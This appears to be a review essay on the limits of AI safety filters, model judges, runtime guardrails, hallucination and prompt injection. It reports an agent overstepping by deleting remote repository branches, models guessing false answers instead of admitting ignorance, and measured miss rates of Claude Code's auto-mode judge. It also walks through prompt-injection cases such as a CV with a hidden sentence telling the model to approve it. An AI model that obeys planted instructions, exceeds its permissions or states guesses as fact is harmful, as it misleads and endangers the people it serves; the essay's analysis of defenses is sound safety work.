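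The theorem proves its result only for some models. Ball and colleagues construct a model for the proof and concede that it may behave in a contrived way. They argue that one such model is enough, because an outside body that can't inspect models needs a filter that works for all of them. This is a good argument against anyone who promises a universal filter, but the theorem doesn't address how often a company's filter for one particular model will fail. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) said that filters like ChatGPT's "can never be completely safe", and its headline and summary left out this distinction.

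The conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), goes further and concludes that spending on safety must match or exceed spending on capability. This doesn't follow from the existence of one bad model. Equal computing power would also not be enough, because the paper's second theorem describes harmful outputs that escape even filters with more computing power than the model. Neither theorem covers detectors that read a model's internal states, an alternative to external filters proposed in *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026).

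In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) consider safety training that makes harmful outputs rarer without making any of them impossible. They argue that a filter limited to a fixed number of queries to such a model always leaves some harm. For part of the argument, they assume the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

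This claim is too strong as stated. A filter that answers every prompt with the same refusal lets no harm through, so the claim can hold only for filters that must return one of the model's answers. Even then, the remaining harm could be negligible. Suppose 10% of answers are harmful, and a filter that detects harm can select from 16 independent answers. It would have to return a harmful answer only when all 16 were harmful, which would happen about once in 10¹⁶ prompts.

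Real filters don't recognise harm that well. Dutt and colleagues tested some simple ones on prompts designed to elicit harm. One filter queried the model several times and chose the answer with the lowest keyword-based risk score. With the model Nemotron-3-Super, the share of harmful answers fell from 24% with one query to 12% with 16 and 9% with 64. The researchers describe this as a plateau above zero, but the rate was still falling at the last measurement. They also used keywords to decide which answers counted as harmful, and acknowledge that the results are not definitive lower bounds.

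### From worst cases to failure rates

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) explain in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* why a proof that no filter is perfect implies little about how often filters fail. They prove that if a model can produce any finite text, an error-free filter exists exactly when an algorithm can decide, for every text, whether it breaks the rule. For some rules, such as "never output a program that would delete a file when run", no such algorithm exists. Any filter for this rule makes infinitely many errors.

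Yet those errors may all be on texts that the model almost never produces. For example, a finite list of outputs can cover all but a millionth of what the model writes in normal use. A filter that passes the permitted texts on this list and blocks everything else never lets a violation through, and it wrongly blocks less than one output in a million. The theorem therefore does not imply a minimum failure rate, although somebody would have to label the list correctly, and no algorithm can do this for every possible list. Real models also have a maximum output length, so an error-free filter exists in principle as an enormous lookup table. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) likewise finds that exact evaluation is possible for finite models.

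In the file example, a monitor that can observe and stop every deletion doesn't have to predict what the program will do, because it can block the delete command when the program issues it.

Average failure rates have their own weakness, which is that attackers look for the rare inputs on which a filter fails. Amer and colleagues give a simple lower bound on the expected loss per use:

expected loss ≥ α × σ × λ

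α is the chance that the user is an attacker, σ is the chance that the attacker gets a forbidden output past the filter, and λ is the least that such an output costs. If one user in 10,000 is an attacker, 5% of attacks succeed and each success costs at least €100,000, the expected loss is at least €0.50 per use, or €500,000 per million uses. This holds however well the filter does with ordinary users. The impossibility proofs don't supply σ, so somebody has to measure it.

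### The argument from Gödel's theorem

Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent, finite set of rules can prove every truth of arithmetic. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) claims to extend the theorem to AI and concludes that some harmful prompts will evade any set of guardrails. But the unprovable statement in its proof is "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n", where x is a forbidden prompt. This statement is about how far x can be compressed, and a filter can block x without proving it. For example, a filter that blocks every prompt would block x.

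Vassilev also claims the result for models with a limited input length, but for these a lookup table could in principle identify every forbidden prompt. The argument therefore adds nothing to the case against perfect guardrails. Amer and colleagues show that Gödel's theorem does apply to some rules. For example, if a model can produce every statement of arithmetic, no filter can block all the false ones and pass all the true ones.

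### One judge and four miss rates

Measured failure rates depend heavily on the cases in the test. Auto mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, uses a model to approve or block actions in place of the user. Anthropic built it partly to stop "overeager" actions, such as when an agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches of a code repository. *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, published on besthub.dev, reports that Anthropic measured a false-alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real requests, and miss rates of 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic tasks and 17% on 52 real overeager actions. Since 17% of 52 is only nine actions, the true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

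With a false-alarm rate of 0.4% and a miss rate of 17%, the million actions from the start of this section would produce about 4,000 false alarms and 17 misses, and about one alarm in fifty would be correct.

An outside test that besthub.dev describes found that the judge missed 115 of 142 violations (81%) and had a false-alarm rate of 19.8%. The test used 128 constructed scenarios, such as cleaning up old branches or restarting a service, and varied how specific the instructions were and how much damage a mistake could do. The judge reviews only some kinds of action and does not review edits to files inside the project, for instance. The published rates imply that 51 of the 115 misses were actions the judge never examined, so a more accurate judge would not have caught them. Among the actions it did examine, it missed 70% of violations.

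Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced the change for most subscription plans in August 2026. hyrax.dev reports a comparison by Anthropic in which the judge blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands, missing 11%, and human testers blocked 143. The testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more approval requests.

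## Studies of how many safety requirements runtime checks can cover

Some rules can be enforced without a judge. For example, an airline's cancellation tool can look up a flight's status and refuse an agent's request to cancel one that has already left. This check is ordinary program code, so it makes none of a judge's errors as long as the flight data are right. But somebody has to write the rule precisely, and the program has to be able to look up the facts.

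Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, studied how often these conditions hold. They call such checks symbolic guardrails, in contrast to neural guardrails, where a model decides. They began with 80 benchmarks for agent safety or security. In 49 (61%), the agent receives no safety instructions. Another 19 (24%) contain only goals such as "If user requests anything unsafe, do not fulfill", with no definition of "unsafe". Together, these 68 benchmarks (85%) have no verifiable requirement. Seven contain rules that somebody could check against a record of the agent's actions, and five were too unclear to classify.

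Benchmark designers who write no rules grade agents by common sense. AgentHarm, for example, requires an agent to refuse to forge a passport, although nobody has told the agent that safety comes before obedience. Most people would agree with that. But CRMArenaPro, which tests business assistants, requires the agent to refuse one question about whether a sales lead is qualified, on privacy grounds, and to answer another with almost the same wording, so no single rule fits both.

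Hong and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks may reflect researchers' interests more than companies' needs, so the 85% figure is not an estimate of how many deployed agents lack written rules.

### Three agents and 126 requirements

The next step was to take three agents with narrow jobs and ask which of their requirements program code could enforce. One agent handles airline bookings (the benchmark τ²-Bench), one is a voice assistant in a car (CAR-bench), and one works with medical records (MedAgentBench). The researchers considered six kinds of check, which they illustrate with an airline agent:

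- **API validation:** before cancelling a ticket, check that it belongs to this user.
- **Schema constraint:** reject any output that is neither a well-formed tool call nor a message to the user.
- **Temporal logic:** block all other tools until the user has logged in.
- **Information flow:** keep data about other passengers from reaching the agent.
- **User confirmation:** have the program, instead of the model, ask the user to confirm.
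- **Response template:** after a cancellation, show a fixed summary instead of text that the model writes.

| Agent | Requirements | Enforceable by code | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 51 | 42 | 82% |
| Car | 18 | 17 | 94% |
| Medical records | 57 | 34 | 60% |
| Total | 126 | 93 | 74% |

Of the 93 enforceable requirements, 88 (95%) need only simple checks, most often API validation. The other five, all medical, need temporal logic or information-flow tracking, which take more work to build.

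The requirements that code could not enforce fall into four kinds:

- **Style:** the medical assistant should stay neutral and avoid offering medical judgement.
- **No hallucination:** the airline agent should give no information that did not come from the user or a tool.
- **Procedure:** the airline agent should ask for the user's details before the details of the trip.
- **Common sense:** the airline agent should not offer compensation unless the user explicitly asks, which leaves open what counts as asking.

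Developers can make some of these requirements enforceable by changing them. They could split the booking into two stages with a separate agent for each, which would fix the order of the questions. They could also block the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". That rule is precise, but the tool would stay blocked for a customer who writes "I want my money back". Hong and colleagues suggest using a model as a judge to check for hallucinations, but this reintroduces the judge's errors.

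### What the checks changed

Hong and colleagues then ran the three agents with and without the checks. In both cases, the agents' instructions included the full rules.

| Test | Model | Runs that broke a rule, without checks | Tasks completed, without checks | Tasks completed, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
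| Medical records | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| Medical records, user seeks a violation | GPT-5 | 62% | not measured | not measured |

With the checks on, no run broke an enforceable rule. This result was guaranteed, because the code that blocked violations was the same code that counted them when the checks were off. The count would have been zero even if a programmer had misread a rule.

The task completion rates were measured, and they rose in every test. The increases were statistically significant for the car and medical agents but not for the airline agent, which had only 50 tasks. The strict model-based gate in the previous section lowered task completion, probably because it blocked so many harmless actions. A precise rule blocks only actions that break it. Hong and colleagues add that a blocked agent receives an error message naming the rule, so it can try again in a permitted way.

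The medical test used only 23 of the 34 enforceable rules. Of the other 11, one was already part of the benchmark, and ten needed expert knowledge that the researchers lacked, such as the right dosage units for each drug.

### What the 74% leaves out

The 74% is a share of written requirements, all weighted equally. A rule about a car's controls counts as much as a rule about a drug dose, so a hospital can't use the figure to estimate what share of its risk the checks would remove. Violations of a single requirement, such as "no hallucination", could account for most of the harm an agent does.

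The count also leaves out any harm that nobody wrote down. Hong and colleagues set aside 100 of their 226 candidate sentences before counting. Some only gave information, and some were rules that a model had invented for tools the agent doesn't have. Others were requirements on the whole system that the agent's behaviour alone cannot satisfy, such as a ban on storing personal data permanently.

The share of requirements that code can enforce may depend on who writes them. The medical benchmark had no safety policy, so the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to write one and added requirements from an automated hazard analysis, which works backwards from possible harms. The analysis produced 5,138 candidates, which the researchers sampled and merged into 38 requirements. Code could enforce 60% of the combined medical list, compared with 86% of the two lists that came with their benchmarks. A list that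 starts from harms may contain more requirements that code can't check, but the difference could also come from the medical subject matter or from how GPT-5.2 wrote the policy.

Hong and colleagues call their rate a conservative lower bound because other engineers might find ways to enforce more. That is reasonable for these three lists, but the bound doesn't extend to general-purpose agents, since none of the 55 benchmarks for such agents contained verifiable rules that apply across tasks. They also count user confirmation as enforcement. The code can guarantee that the question appears, but the user may click "yes" without reading it.

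### Six criteria and a purchasing agent

A company with its own list needs a way to sort it. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, proposes six criteria. A requirement suits a runtime check if:

- someone has to prevent the harm before the action, because a later review would be too late;
- a machine can observe the relevant facts before the action;
- the requirement fits into a crisp rule;
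- applying it takes little social or ethical judgement;
- mistakes are hard to undo;
- the logs can show clearly what the control did.

Koch applies them to an agent that compares suppliers' quotes and drafts purchase orders.

| Requirement | Suitability for a runtime check | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Only approved vendors receive orders | high | vendor list, checked before each order |
| Purchases above €5,000 need human approval | high | approval step |
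| The agent uses only the systems it needs | high to medium | limited credentials, permission checks |
| Supplier ranking stays fair, explainable and contestable | low | design of the ranking, audits, human review of exceptions |
| Every change can be attributed and replayed | medium to high | logging during the run, storage and replay afterwards |

The first two requirements easily meet the criteria. The vendor's identity and the amount are known before the order goes out, and a program can compare the vendor with a list and the amount with a number.

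Koch objects that the requirement for a "fair and contestable" ranking is too open-ended to turn safely into a fixed check before an action. The requirement also combines separate demands for explanation, contestability and fairness. A program could check that every ranking comes with an explanation, but it would struggle to check that the explanation is true. A supplier can contest a ranking only if somebody at the company hears complaints and can change the result. Fairness needs a definition, and one plausible definition is that equally good small and large suppliers come first equally often, which applies to many rankings together. The company could easily enforce a ban on using a supplier's size, but the agent might still favour large suppliers because they quote faster. Koch warns against narrowing a broad requirement into a misleading rule like this.

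Koch describes the work as a proposed method and has not tried it on a deployed agent. The criteria have no weights or cut-offs, so two reviewers could rate the same requirement differently. A trial could measure how often reviewers agree.

### Limits that designers state

Designers of runtime systems publish lists of the risks their systems leave. *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, the source of the earlier example of a permitted but unwise action, also lists misleading summaries and subtly harmful code changes from an agent that an attacker has manipulated. Only a careful human reviewer can catch these. Another risk is that the agent must send its working text, including any confidential data, to the model provider. And as a company adds rules in different tools, the rules may start to conflict.

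Tallam treats inaccurate summaries as a matter of model quality, outside the scope of the architecture. The two designs differ here only in how they classify the problem. If an agent reports that a failing database is healthy, an engineer who relies on the report is equally misled under either design.

*The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) covers only effects, meaning actions such as database writes and calls to other software. It describes an agent whose outgoing emails pass through a filter, but which can still leak confidential data by putting it into a web address and opening that address with an unfiltered browsing tool. McCann proposes letting programs act only by submitting a structured request to a single checkpoint. Machine-checked proofs in a companion paper support the claim that nothing bypasses the checkpoint.

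Passing a checkpoint shows only that a request has the required permission, so an agent allowed to browse could still send data to the wrong address unless someone has written a rule about addresses. McCann says that a system with a bad policy will enforce it faithfully, and that output quality, bias and fairness need other mechanisms.

All three designs therefore leave false statements to other safeguards, as Hong and colleagues did in their count. None of the designers measured how often the remaining harms occur. Tallam tested only the core of the policy engine, and *Containing the Autonomous Operator* reports no measurements.

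### Rules over whole action paths

Koch's €5,000 rule has a gap if the program checks each order separately. An agent that needs €12,000 of laptops could place three €4,000 orders without anyone having to approve them. A monitor that tracks earlier orders could catch this, which is a good reason to monitor more than the next action.

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, give such rules a general form:

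π(A, P, s*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

The function takes the agent with its registered details (A), the path of steps it has taken so far (P), the step it proposes (s*), and a record that all the company's agents share (Σ), and returns the probability that the proposed step breaks the rule. Ordinary permissions use only the agent's identity and the type of step.

A rule over P might let an agent open personal data only after a classification step. Another might raise the risk score of an external message according to the most sensitive data the agent has read. Other rules need Σ, the shared record. For example, a bank must keep its traders from learning what its advisory side knows about pending deals. If an advisory agent reads a deal file and then delegates a task to a trading agent, both agents may stay within their own permissions, and only the shared record connects the two events.

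The shared record also partly overcomes the limit on monitors that examine single runs, because a company can treat everything its agents do as one long run. Any breach of a cap on total orders to a supplier then happens at a specific step, even if the orders come from twenty sessions. This doesn't help with the scheduling assistant, whose leak appears only when someone compares runs that differ in the private reason.

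To use these rules, a company needs a log of every step with its inputs and outputs, sensitivity labels on its data, and a shared record that stays current. In the software that Kaptein and colleagues describe, the record updates with a delay, so it may miss violations when many agents act at once. The log also doesn't show what happens inside a script that an agent writes and runs as a single step.

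The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. The scores in the existing software are ratings of severity, because nobody yet has enough logs with labelled violations to turn them into probabilities. This causes trouble when the system combines rules. The formula for the chance that a step breaks at least one rule is:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ)

If twenty rules each return 0.05, v is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64, so the system might block a step that no single rule would have blocked. Kaptein and colleagues list such interactions among their open problems.

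### Statistics that build up over many decisions

*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) adds running statistics in a system called RiskGate. It tracks whether an agent's mix of actions is changing, whether the system blocks some groups more often than others, and whether a series of actions matches a known fraud pattern.

In Marín and Chaudhary's first worked example, someone tries to make five transfers of $4,800 to one account, each below the $5,000 limit for a second approval. The statistic for detecting changes in behaviour reaches only about 0.002, far below its alarm threshold of 0.085. The fraud rule stops the fifth transfer, because it looks for three or more transfers to one destination that are each below the limit but together reach it. The third transfer already meets those conditions, and Marín and Chaudhary don't explain why the rule doesn't block it.

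The bias test compares the block rate for one group, pₛ, with the rate for everyone else, pᵣ:

Z = |pₛ − pᵣ| ÷ √( p(1 − p)(1/nₛ + 1/nᵣ) )

Here p is the overall block rate, and nₛ and nᵣ are the numbers of decisions. A large Z means chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. RiskGate raises an alert only if the gap also exceeds 25 percentage points.

The second example follows 500 loan applications, 60 of them from a minority group. The system at first blocks 12% of applications from each group, but its rate for the minority then climbs steadily to 38%. By the end it has blocked about 15 minority applicants, compared with about seven at the original rate. The best argument for statistics of this kind is that no single decision here breaks a rule, so a check on individual applications would find nothing.

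Marín and Chaudhary calculate that the gap becomes statistically significant at about application 408, and that a separate, lower limit on the gap would trigger an intervention at application 300. But the alert requires a gap of 25 points as well as statistical significance. The current gap reaches 25 points only at about application 481, and the cumulative gap, which the significance test uses, is still only about 13 points after all 500. Lasting block rates of 12% for the majority and 36% for the minority would never raise the alert, because the gap is 24 points, even though the minority's rate is three times as high.

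The bias in this example also comes from RiskGate itself, whose blocking threshold adapts to past results and drifts against the minority. The test compares how often RiskGate blocks each group. To find bias in the agent's recommendations, a lender would have to record those by group too. RiskGate's standard groups are based on the tool and the customer's service tier, so the test would miss a gap between men and women until someone added gender data. Small groups take longest to assess, and in the example the test can't run before application 250, when the minority reaches 30 cases.

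Both examples are calculations with assumed numbers. Marín and Chaudhary report no measured detection or false-alarm rates, and they assume that the intervention at application 300 would slow the growth of the gap. They also assessed on paper how well RiskGate would cover eleven documented agent failures. They rated its coverage high for two, partial for eight and low for one. The low rating was for a case of agents collaborating, because RiskGate keeps separate statistics for each agent.

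A shared record like the one Kaptein and colleagues propose could fill that last gap within a company, but their framework covers only one organisation. If someone splits the $24,000 among five banks, each bank records one ordinary transfer. If six lenders refuse a borrower because they all use the same model, the borrower appears in each lender's statistics as a single refusal.

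## Tests of errors that come from how models are built

One airline rule required the agent to give only information that came from the user or a tool, and program code could not enforce it. When no check can enforce such a rule, the number of violations depends on the model. A developer may be able to reduce errors that come from training by training the next model differently, but errors that come from the architecture will probably recur in every model with the same design.

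### Why models make up birthdays

A language model generates text one token at a time. A token can be a word or a piece of a word. During pretraining, the first stage of training, developers adjust the model until it gives high probability to the text in a huge collection of documents. The result is called a base model.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

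A common explanation is that a model commits itself to "His birthday is" and then has to finish the sentence. Kalai and colleagues give this little weight, since human speakers also produce one word at a time. Their own explanation applies to any model that developers fit to a distribution of text, whether or not it predicts the next word. It compares writing with a yes-or-no test in which half the statements are valid and the other half are random plausible errors. A language model can take this test by classing a statement as valid if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, where E is the set of plausible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that:

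err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's own statements that are false, err_iiv is the share of the "is it valid" (iiv) test that it gets wrong, and V is the set of valid statements. δ measures calibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it classifies as valid and their total probability in the training distribution. The proof assumes that the training data contain no errors.

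For example, suppose there are 1,000 people, each with one true birthday and 364 false ones, and a model has learned 800 of the true ones. For the other 200 people, it spreads its guesses evenly over the year. In the test it accepts the 800 true statements it knows and rejects everything else, including 200 true statements it doesn't know. These are a fifth of the valid half, so it gets 10% of the test wrong. Its calibration is perfect, so δ is 0:

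err ≥ 2 × 0.10 − 1/364 − 0 ≈ 19.7%

If this model states the birthday of a random person, it is wrong 19.9% of the time, just above the minimum.

The model could avoid all these errors by never mentioning the 200 people. It would then give all its probability to statements that make up only 80% of the training distribution, so δ would be 0.2 and the right-hand side would fall below zero. Pretraining discourages this because it rewards a close match with the training text, which keeps δ small. Kalai and colleagues therefore conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample to the broader claim is a system that combines a calculator with a database of questions and answers, and otherwise replies "I don't know".

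They also estimate that a base model's error rate on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, should be at least about as high as the share of those facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of them wrong. The reasoning comes from Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen exactly once in a sample to estimate the probability that the next item would be new. The exact theorem subtracts correction terms, which are large for small datasets. For a calibrated model in this example, it guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% with a million training examples and about 18% with 100 million.

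An earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, does not distinguish true statements from false ones. *Innovation* (2026) points out that a "fact" in that version is anything in the training documents, so a model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating whenever it writes a true sentence that is not in Wikipedia. The 2025 version separates valid statements from errors, but it unrealistically assumes that the training data contain no errors. Kalai and colleagues expect error rates to be higher with real data, because models also repeat the mistakes in their training documents.

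### Scoring that rewards guessing

Developers could use further training after pretraining to teach a model to admit when it doesn't know something, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give credit for a right answer but score both a wrong answer and "I don't know" as zero. If a model has a 30% chance of guessing a date correctly, guessing therefore earns 0.3 points on average, while admitting uncertainty earns none.

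"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that each question state a confidence target t. A correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. With a target of 90%, the penalty is 9 points. If a model is 80% sure, its expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point, so it does better by saying that it doesn't know. The paper recommends using this scoring in mainstream benchmarks, because if only a few specialised tests penalise guessing, a model that guesses will still score higher on all the others.

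This is a plausible explanation for why hallucinations persist after later training, but a survey of ten benchmarks shows only that the incentive exists, not how much of the guessing it causes.

### Measured rates from 4% to 59%

*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), two reports from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, give very different hallucination rates for leading models. The rates should be similar if architecture fixed them. The company's AA-Omniscience test asks factual questions on many topics. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions on which a model guesses, out of those it does not answer correctly.

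| Model | Developer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 59% |

The highest rate is about fifteen times the lowest, which is strong evidence against a fixed rate. This gap doesn't show what Google did differently, since these models differ in more than their training. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of that model's overall improvement to fewer hallucinations. But newer models do not always guess less, as the two versions of Astra show.

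A low rate is also not enough to make a model useful, since a model that always replied "I don't know" would have a rate of 0%. Carbon guessed more often than Argon but answered 58% of the questions correctly, compared with Argon's 48%. Argon gave false answers to about 2% of all questions and Carbon to about 5%.

The test's overall scores, 46 for Argon and 54 for Carbon, fit a rule that subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. If the same rule produced Claude Opus 5.5's score of 48, it answered about 65% of the questions correctly and 17% incorrectly. A law firm would probably prefer Carbon, which answers fewer questions correctly than Opus but makes far fewer false statements. A quiz writer who will look up every answer anyway might prefer Opus.

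This test subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which is equivalent to setting a confidence target of 50%, so it already penalises the kind of guessing that Kalai and colleagues describe. OpenAI's models still guess on more than half of the questions they can't answer.

### What a check on false statements needs

A runtime check can catch some hallucinations by asking the model the same question several times. If the model gives three different dates for one person's birthday, it is clearly guessing, and the check can replace the answer with "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues cite work that detects hallucinations through such inconsistencies, and other work that finds signs of uncertainty in a model's internal states.

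Checks based on a model's own outputs fail when the model is confidently wrong. If a model has learned a common misconception from its training documents, it may give the same false answer every time. Its probabilities then contain no sign of the error, and when asked to check its answer, it relies on the same misconception. A second model helps only to the extent that it learned something different. To catch these errors reliably, the check needs information that doesn't come from the model, such as an order database or a register of court rulings.

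Such a source usually answers only part of the question. A register can show that a ruling exists, but someone still has to read the ruling to find out whether it supports a claim against a landlord. Many of a chatbot's statements, such as advice on how to comfort a friend, cannot be checked against any register.

### Instructions and data in one stream

The architecture is more clearly responsible for prompt injection. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explained the problem in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In his example, a recruiter's system instructs a model to score whether a candidate's CV meets the requirements, but the candidate has hidden a sentence in the CV that tells the model to approve it. The model receives the recruiter's instruction and the CV as a single sequence of tokens and predicts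 what comes next. Nothing in this process prevents it from treating the hidden sentence as an instruction.

Databases once had a similar weakness. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field on a web page, and the database runs it. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the text that users type, so the database never runs that text as a command. David C argues that language models have no equivalent. Developers can label untrusted text, train models to prioritise the developer's instructions, or run detectors for attacks. With all of these methods, they are trying to add a distinction between instructions and data that language models lack.

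David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and tells companies to treat prompt injection as a residual risk that no product will remove. He adds that if a system can't tolerate that risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

This is an expert's judgement about how current models work. He says in one passage that the risk can't be mitigated, but in another only that there is "a good chance" it never will be properly mitigated. A future architecture might reliably record where each token came from, much as some processors tag memory by purpose, but the model would still have to respect those tags in everything it did. Until someone builds such a model, training can make a model less likely to follow a planted instruction, but can't rule it out.

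Measured failure rates depend heavily on the tasks. In the earlier tests of an agent without a gate, about 12% of attacks succeeded in one group of tasks and none did in the office tasks. The rates that developers publish for their own models also depend on which tasks and attacks they choose. These rates may also understate how often a determined attacker would succeed, since such an attacker can keep adjusting an attack until it works. David C recommends logging failed tool calls because they may reveal an attacker who is still experimenting.

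### Limiting what a planted instruction can do

No filter reliably recognises every attack, so David C puts more weight on ordinary program code that limits what the system can do. He recommends a rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model reads text from someone, its permissions drop to that person's. An assistant that has opened a stranger's email could not then open confidential files, whatever the email told it to do and even if nobody noticed the attack.

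The rule also blocks legitimate work. Suppose a supplier writes to ask for a meeting next week. An assistant that reads the message loses access to the company's calendar, because the supplier doesn't have access to it, so the assistant can't suggest a time. An employee has to suggest one instead, or the company has to make an exception that an attacker could also use.

Other designs divide the work so that untrusted text never reaches the part of the system that chooses actions. David C credits Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, with one of the first major publications on preventing prompt injection through design. In a simple version, one model reads only the user's request and writes a plan, such as "find the total on this invoice, then pay our usual printer". A second model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and returns a number. An instruction planted in the invoice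 might change the amount paid but not who receives it. A spending limit could restrict that damage.

This separation restricts the agent more when its next step should depend more on what it reads. Paying an invoice is easy to plan in advance. But if a user writes "Do whatever Anna asks for in her email", the system can't plan until it has read the email, which could also contain a planted instruction. A strict version of the design has to refuse this request or ask the user to approve each step.

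RAND's *How AI Architecture Shapes Security Risk* states that most real-world failures start in the code that connects a model to its tools and data, not in the model. It gives no figures, so the proportion is hard to assess. But the connecting code does largely determine how much damage a failure causes. In the recruiter's system, a planted sentence might win one candidate an undeserved interview. If the model could also search the other applicants' files and send email, the sentence might expose everyone's personal data.

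### Easy questions with several tries

Models can also misread what an image clearly shows. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that leading systems struggled with simple tasks such as counting the objects in an image. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of such tasks built at Google. One question shows coffee mugs, and the model must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must give the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

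To build Humanity's First Exam, Google DeepMind researchers identified 23 basic skills from widely shared social media posts about silly errors by AI models. They then wrote new questions that each tested one skill. Each question had to be easy to explain and solvable without expert knowledge, and a wrong answer from a leading model had to seem absurd. At least one of five models from spring 2026 also had to answer the question incorrectly at least once in four attempts. The final test has 544 prompts on 20 skills. The prompts form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

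Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The five best answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, and they solved every family of prompt variants when allowed four attempts. When they had to answer all the variants in a family correctly across repeated attempts, their average fell to 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The least consistent model passed only 18.6% of families under this stricter rule, though it could solve almost all of them with four attempts.

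Each family has four prompts, and a model attempts each prompt four times, giving sixteen answers. If errors fell at random, a model that answers correctly 97% of the time would get all sixteen right in only about 61% of families (0.97¹⁶). The best models did so much more often, so their errors must cluster in certain families. In the roughly 14% of families where they made at least one error, they were wrong about a fifth of the time.

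A model that is consistent on easy questions is not necessarily cautious on hard ones. GPT-6.2 Astra had the top score, 92.4%, according to Faisal, and it also had the highest rate of guessing in the table above.

Kelly and colleagues chose questions that had already caused trouble, so their test doesn't measure how often models make such errors in ordinary use. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions, takes a different approach, arguing that a test of perception should establish, independently of how models perform, that people can solve its questions. It also found consistent weaknesses in models, so the way Kelly and colleagues selected their questions probably doesn't fully explain the errors they found.

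### Why more reasoning helps less with images

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*. Extra reasoning before answering helped models far less with images than with text and symbols.

An older error with text suggests a possible reason. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered two or three. The model receives the word as four tokens (D, EEP, SEE and K) instead of individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step, can overcome this apparent architectural limit because it has learned how to spell. It recovers the letters by spelling the word out, and correctly counts one D.

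More reasoning may not fix errors about images, because a model converts the picture into numerical codes before it starts to reason. If the codes don't record which mugs have steam, reasoning can't restore that information. Kelly and colleagues' results fit this explanation but don't prove it, because a model might have the information and fail to use it. The best models solve every family at least some of the time, so they can't be missing the information completely. The large differences between the 18 models also suggest that better training or better image processing can reduce these errors a lot.

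Models can also give different answers to the same question because they usually choose each token partly at random. A developer can make a model always choose the most probable token, but then it may give the same wrong answer every time, and a small change to the question can still change the answer.

A runtime check could ask the model three times and accept an answer that appears at least twice. If each try has an 80% chance of being right, this raises the chance of accepting the right answer to about 90%. But if the model gets a particular picture right only a quarter of the time, the check has only a 16% chance of accepting the right answer, and it will often accept a wrong one if the model repeats the same mistake. For a warehouse that uses a model to count boxes in photographs, weighing the pallet would be a better check, because the scale's reading does not depend on the model.

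## Experiments on what training data leaves in a model

Some of a model's faults come from its architecture, but many others come from its training data. Each document in pretraining slightly changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and a developer can't open the model afterwards to find or undo those changes. After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples.

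A check on single outputs can miss problems that come from training data. Some unwanted behaviour appears only in rare conditions. In other cases, each output looks normal and a pattern is visible only across thousands of them. Problems can also come from what the data lacked, such as enough text in a user's language.

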